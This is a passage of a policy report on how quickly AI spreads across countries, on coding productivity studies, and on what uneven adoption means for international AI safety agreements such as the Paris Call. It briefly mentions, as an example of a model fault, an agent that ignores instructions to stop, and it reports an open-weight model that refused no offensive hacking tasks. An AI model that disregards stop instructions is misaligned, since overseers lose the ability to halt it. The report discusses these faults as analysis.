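| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

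Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the lag on private benchmarks is probably closer to the lag on real tasks. The three-month estimate is best treated as a minimum.

Even if open-weight models match the strongest closed models within several months, the delay matters for cybersecurity, because defenders can fix a lot of software in half a year. Uren (2026), a cybersecurity writer, argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over who may use Mythos moot, but that would follow only if the delay were worthless. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the strongest open-weight model on cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

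Restrictions become less effective once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test. Nobody can add safeguards to copies that users have already downloaded.

People who want to run an open-weight model on their own computer wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier. In a country that American companies do not serve, a new AI capability therefore becomes available roughly three months to a year after its first public release, and adoption takes much longer.

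### More code, but not much more software

Even a correct forecast of AI use can overstate the results of that use. The most detailed evidence comes from programming, where AI use is heaviest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's records of AI use to find when each developer had taken up a tool. They then matched each one with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same period might have included people who were quietly using AI.

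One study estimated the combined effect of three generations of coding tools, from automatic code completion to agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

The last two figures are not quite comparable with the 180%, which includes agents that work alone. The researchers did not estimate those agents' effect on releases because such agents cannot release software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Excluding them, the increase in commits was about 140%, still far above 30%.

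Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the people who review, test and release the code. In their model, output depends on both the code and this human effort, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. An elasticity that low means that more of one hardly makes up for a shortage of the other. With equal weights, which are an assumption made here for simplicity, the formula for one stage is

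output = (0.5 × code^(−3) + 0.5 × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If both inputs start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Unlimited code would add almost nothing more. Software passes through several such stages, and some of the gain disappears at each.

New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces in the study. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be, and some projects deliver software to users continuously without publishing a formal release.

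Evidence on whole projects is weaker but points the same way. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that activity in open-source projects rose briefly after they adopted AI and then declined, though in the main sample neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance. The 50% increase in projects per developer suggests that developers who produce more may be spreading their work over more projects.

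The gains are smaller outside programming. *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?* (Fisher, 2025) describes a survey in which AI saved workers 2.8% of their time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day, but had not yet visibly changed their earnings or hours.

Errors also reduce the gain. Anthropic estimated from the time Claude saves on individual tasks that widespread adoption could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. Allowing for tasks that Claude fails lowered the estimate to 1.2 points with data from its chatbot and 1.0 with data from businesses that connect to Claude directly. Those figures are for models from late 2025, and newer ones fail less often. But they also assume widespread adoption, so the gain should be smaller in a country with half the American level of use.

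### Decades or years

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known argument that AI will take decades to transform economies. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish inventing new methods, developing products, people deciding to adopt those products, and the slower spread of use through society, which often requires organizations and laws to change. They argue that each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention does little to speed up the others.

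In their guide they add that "deployment is not diffusion", using "deployment" to mean availability. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but then took a year to reach 200 million, because the first wave were curious early adopters. They also note that most American doctors use AI, but mainly for mundane tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

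AI may be deployed faster than earlier technologies because adoption lags have historically declined and because AI is software. A company can improve a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. AI agents might also do much of the work that delayed earlier technologies, such as connecting a new system to a firm's records. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not do anything a human does, including managing other AIs. If a model can't yet do a task, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

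Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology, so better models do not remove them. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century systems, although the drawbacks of not modernizing them are obvious. In some fields, competition cancels out the gains from AI. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write longer briefs, the judge has more to read and the clients are no better off.

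One argument for fast deployment is that existing firms do not all have to change, because new firms that start with AI, and have no old records or procedures, could take business from slow ones. Some human steps may also disappear. Demirer expects AI to speed up approvals and similar paperwork, though not steps that depend on technical or institutional knowledge. The main disagreement is over why people remain in a process. Better models will shorten the delay if AI cannot yet do their part, but not if a law, an insurer or a customer insists on a person.

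The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan cited 2024 estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Bick and colleagues estimated that the share of hours had reached 5.2% by early 2026. If growth continues on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 80%, the share would reach 20% by early 2027 if it started at 0.5%, or by late 2031 if it started at 3.5%. Both dates are sooner than "decades" might suggest, but the ceiling is a guess, and workers could use AI for a fifth of their hours before the economy is reorganized around it.

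According to Microsoft, programmers created 45% more new GitHub projects in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) examines 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, whose lead over other countries is shrinking. This supports the view that software tools spread quickly across borders. But the modest rise in releases supports the opposing view, that human effort is the bottleneck. So does employment, since the United States had about 4% more software developers in March 2026 than a year earlier.

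In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the full change to everyday life could take a century, because most people have not gained tangible new goods from AI.

Narayanan (2026), an advocate of the slow view, holds in *What will be left for us to work on?* that this view is correct "unless and until" a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself, makes future effects unlike earlier ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, although models improve rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check. They expect capabilities to keep growing quickly and think governments can loosen bottlenecks. For example, they ask how to speed up the clinical trials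 that delay new drugs for years. On that view, the length of the adoption lag depends partly on policy and will differ between countries with different regulators.

A forecaster can use different adoption speeds for different kinds of work. AI could spread quickly in work that one person can finish and check at a screen, such as writing a draft or a small program, but it will probably take longer to spread in work that needs other people's consent, as the figures on releases suggest.

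### Screen work and physical work

Countries that deploy AI early in offices will not always be early in factories. Software can improve for every user at once, but a factory can use a new capability only if its machines support it. Robots last about 12 years, so a country that keeps a constant number replaces about a twelfth of them each year. If every robot sold from 2027 on could do some new task, only a quarter of that country's robots could do it after three years. In China, which is adding robots much faster, about 40% could do it after three years at the 2025 pace. Software updates might let some older robots do the task, but many lack the cameras or sensors they would need.

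theahura expects robotics to catch up, since investors are pouring money into it. Even so, the conditions that led countries to buy robots in the past will affect who buys the next ones.

| | AI User Share, second quarter of 2026 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 64.3% | 873 |
| South Korea | 40.6% | 1,066 |
| United States | 33.0% | 323 |
| Japan | 24.7% | 452 |

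Singapore and South Korea are well placed to deploy AI early in both office and physical work. The United States will probably be ahead of Japan in office work because its workers use AI intensively, but Japan has more factories ready for better robots. China is likely to deploy AI early in factories because it buys more than half of the world's new robots. Forecasts for physical work should also account for population aging, which has no clear effect on chatbot use.

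AI can also help with physical work by advising the person who does it. Epoch AI tested models on photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. A mechanic in a country with few robots could photograph an engine and ask what to do next. Where wages are too low to justify a robot, AI will probably first reach manual work this way, and the spread of this use will depend on phones, data prices and language.

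## What adoption lags mean for international safety agreements

Some governments negotiating over AI safety represent countries where most working-age people use generative AI, and others represent countries where few do. This difference could make agreement harder or easier. Researchers have measured many of the differences between countries, but not their effect on negotiations, because there are too few agreements to study.

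Much of the evidence comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, with members from countries including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. In its first report, published in July 2026, the panel found that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week but that use is far lower in the Global South than in the North.

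| How uneven adoption might matter | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Countries meet harms and benefits at different times | Adoption rates, and effects on jobs that appear in some countries and not in others | Governments want rules at different times |
| Late adopters can learn from early ones | Models are less safe in languages with little online text, so some lessons will not transfer | Early adopters' experience leads to better rules elsewhere |
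| Aging countries lose more from restraint | Aging countries install more robots, but aging has no clear effect on AI software | Their governments resist limits on AI |
| Importers of AI have less leverage and expertise | Many governments lack technical staff and take no part in the main discussions | They get worse terms or stay out |

### Countries at different stages

According to the UN panel, employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A government whose young people are losing work has more reason to want rules on AI. But late adoption is unlikely to explain the gap, since Danish firms led the EU in AI use in 2025. Labor law and training may matter more, and countries will still differ in these as adoption rises.

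Timing alone could still prevent agreement. Suppose four countries follow the invented diffusion curves of the leader, the late starter, the slow climber and the country with a 40% ceiling, and each will support binding rules on AI use once 40% of its people use it. The leader would support the rules in year 2, the late starter in year 3 and the slow climber around year 4.5, when 74% of people in the leading country would already use AI. The fourth country would never quite reach 40%, so a treaty that needed all four would never come into force.

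Low adoption can also make agreement easier, because a rule would disrupt few firms in a country that uses little AI. When twelve governments agreed in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 to keep military bases off the continent, none of them was earning much there. If AI follows that pattern, the best time to agree on rules for a particular use is before many firms depend on it.

Late adopters can see what goes wrong elsewhere if early adopters report it. But they may face different harms. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that works through mobile money platforms in local languages, which safeguards designed around American users might miss. Reports from early adopters should therefore help most with faults in the models themselves, such as an agent that ignores instructions to stop.

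The argument that aging countries give up more by slowing AI down, because they are short of workers, is well supported only for factory robots. A limit on training new frontier models would still let an aging country buy robots and use existing AI, so aging should matter mainly for rules that restrict use.

Countries that import all their AI have a more immediate problem. The UN panel found that most governments, including many in advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Participation may be widening, since 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never joined a discussion on AI before, according to a UN news report (allAfrica, 2026).

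In the same report, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, says a government "kill switch" to cut off a laboratory's models in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale". A company could refuse Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, and lose almost nothing, but the European Union, with about 450 million, could insist. As adoption rises, a seller has more customers to lose, but the country also becomes more dependent on the product, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

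### How many countries a rule needs

A rule on developing frontier models can work with few members because few countries can train them. According to the UN panel, in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) gives the same shares, but its dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, particularly for China, where owners disclose little.

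Some other countries matter because they supply the equipment. The panel names three companies that each have at least 80% of their world market: ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips; TSMC, which manufactures those chips; and Nvidia, which designs AI chips. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so a rule that relied on controlling chips would also need the cooperation of the Netherlands and Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its territory, which would make it hard for China and Taiwan to sign the same treaty.

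An agreement with few members may not be enough for long. If computing power doubled every year everywhere, then in a little over three years the clusters outside the United States and China would have as much as all 500 clusters have now. An agreement that applied above a fixed amount of computing power would then need many more members. Strict limits in only two countries could also push companies to build elsewhere.

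Rules on how AI is used need broad membership from the start. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters but, by Microsoft's estimates, only about a quarter of the world's AI users. Their share of users is still below half if the Chinese government's much higher count is right. If incidents rise with the number of users, a reporting system that covered only these two countries would miss more than half of them. It would also collect little information about failures in languages that few people in those countries speak.

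Misuse is even harder to control through agreements, because an attacker can work from a country that has signed none. Open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by some months, run as well there as anywhere else. Guterres told the UN Security Council on November 24 that both states and non-state armed groups can now obtain military AI capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

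A rule on frontier models needs few members, but it may still be hard to agree on because the two countries that matter most are rivals. Each may fear that the other would use any pause to get ahead.

### Ding's argument about national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a reason to think that being first matters less than governments assume. Ding argues that a country gains more power by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every industry, through its whole economy over several decades. The more familiar account is that a country gains power by dominating a fast-growing new industry and keeping the profits.

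Ding's evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through many American industries. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never overtook it. Ding attributes these results largely to how many ordinary engineers each country trained, because firms need them to adapt new technology to their own work.

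Applied to AI, this argument implies that a short lead at the frontier matters less. If a third of workers use AI in one country and half do in another, the first country would need models 50% more useful to each user to get the same gain per worker. If its leaders believed Ding, they could expect to lose little long-run economic power by accepting a limit on training new models, as long as firms could keep putting existing models to use.

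By the same argument, a government that sees widespread use of AI as the source of its power will resist rules that slow it, such as licensing or mandatory testing for ordinary business software. China's "AI Plus" plan, which targets 70% penetration by 2027, suggests that its government already values diffusion highly. Ding's theory therefore implies that agreements become easier to reach if they need only a few countries and harder if they need many.

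A strong objection is that AI, unlike machine tools or computers, may be able to do much of the research needed to improve itself. If so, a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing. Military and intelligence agencies could also gain from a superior model without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it, and a government that fears a surprise cyberattack will not be reassured by its rival's low adoption rate. Ding's history is a good reason to doubt that losing a race for the best model means economic decline, but it is much weaker evidence about security.

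There are also few historical cases, and Ding already knew their outcomes when he chose and interpreted them. Even if the theory is correct, it will slow a race only if leaders believe it.

### The agreements of 2026

On September 21, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses capability thresholds. As of September 23, the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and France had not signed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

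France then hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments signed it on November 9: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society groups. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

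The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also accepted independent evaluation and oversight by national authorities. The French AI safety group CeSIA told Stanciuc that the declaration was too weak, and it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Élysée's copy, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian copy does not.

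Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) both give a one-year deadline, but the UN news report that allAfrica carried quotes a more modest request, for countries to "begin discussions". The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that cannot apply the measures alone.

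Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. The next obvious occasion is the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is preparing its next annual report for that meeting, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

In September, UN Secretary-General Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not work if companies or countries adopted them in isolation and nobody could verify them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). None of the autumn's statements has yet created a means of verification.

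### Do high-adoption countries sign more often?

Countries that use a lot of AI might care more about its safety and sign more agreements. The signatures at the call's launch in September fit this pattern. Six of the ten economies with the highest AI User Share signed: the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Ireland, Norway, Spain and the Netherlands. France, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Qatar did not. Of the other 137 economies in Microsoft's data, at most 14 signed, or about one in ten.

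But the ten are also rich, and rich countries have more diplomats and more contact with AI companies. Personal and regional ties probably mattered too, since six of the 20 countries are Nordic or Baltic. Several countries with low AI use also signed, including Kenya and Kazakhstan.

Comparing countries with similar incomes removes some of these differences. The G7 is a convenient group because nobody chose its members for their AI use. The figures are for the first half of 2025.

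| | AI User Share | September call | Paris Call, at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 40.9% | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | No | No |
| Canada | 33.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | 26.5% | Yes | No |
| United States | 26.3% | No | No |
| Italy | 25.8% | No | No |
| Japan | 16.7% | No | No |
| **Average AI use, signatories** | | 30.0% | 37.2% |
| **Average AI use, others** | | 29.2% | 26.3% |

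Signatories and non-signatories had almost the same average AI use in September, but signatories were 11 points ahead in November. France, which signed the Paris Call as its host, accounts for most of the change. Two of the 21 pairs of G7 countries have an average at least as high as France and Canada's, so a pair picked at random would have an average that high about one time in ten.

This comparison covers only seven countries and two declarations, so it can't confirm or rule out a link between adoption and signing. The errors in Microsoft's estimates are also large enough to change some countries' rankings. Signing required little of governments, since neither text is binding. By November 23, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government behind the Paris Call, three times the number at its launch, according to allAfrica. A government that signs a declaration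 may still refuse a treaty that requires it to give something up.

### Sharing access and benefits

Members of an agreement could offer reluctant countries something in return for joining. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run AI. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Macron suggested pressure instead, arguing that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to enter markets.

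The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after members agreed on a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

Benefits can persuade a country to join a safety agreement only if it can't get them without joining. Free chatbots and open-weight models are available to almost everyone, so promising access to them would persuade few governments. Computing power, trained evaluators and early warnings about dangerous faults are scarcer, so they would be stronger incentives. Bringing in a country with no large AI clusters adds little to a rule on frontier training, but it could add millions of users to an incident-reporting system and deny attackers a base. Tying benefits to commitments on reporting and misuse therefore makes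 sense.

The objection to spreading AI faster is that it also spreads risk. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. AI can be harder than a reactor to control after delivery. The UN panel rates developers' ability to prevent misuse of open-weight models as "almost none", because others can retrain the models for malicious purposes. It also judges the Global South especially vulnerable to misuse, because many countries there have limited means to defend themselves.

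Supplying AI as an online service is safer, because the provider can watch for misuse and cut off an abuser. But the provider can also cut off a whole country, and the panel warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. A government like Mottley's therefore has the most reason to distrust the arrangement that best protects other countries. A contract could allow the provider to withdraw service only for specific, independently confirmed abuses, though a small country might struggle to enforce it against a foreign company.

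Some benefits carry much less risk. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, and a screening tool is of little use to an attacker. Paying for countries to test models in their own languages would build expertise there and show developers where their safeguards fail. These offers may be too small to persuade a government that mainly wants computing power. A shared pool of chips would be more attractive, but its sponsors would have to decide who may use it and find a way to check what those users run.
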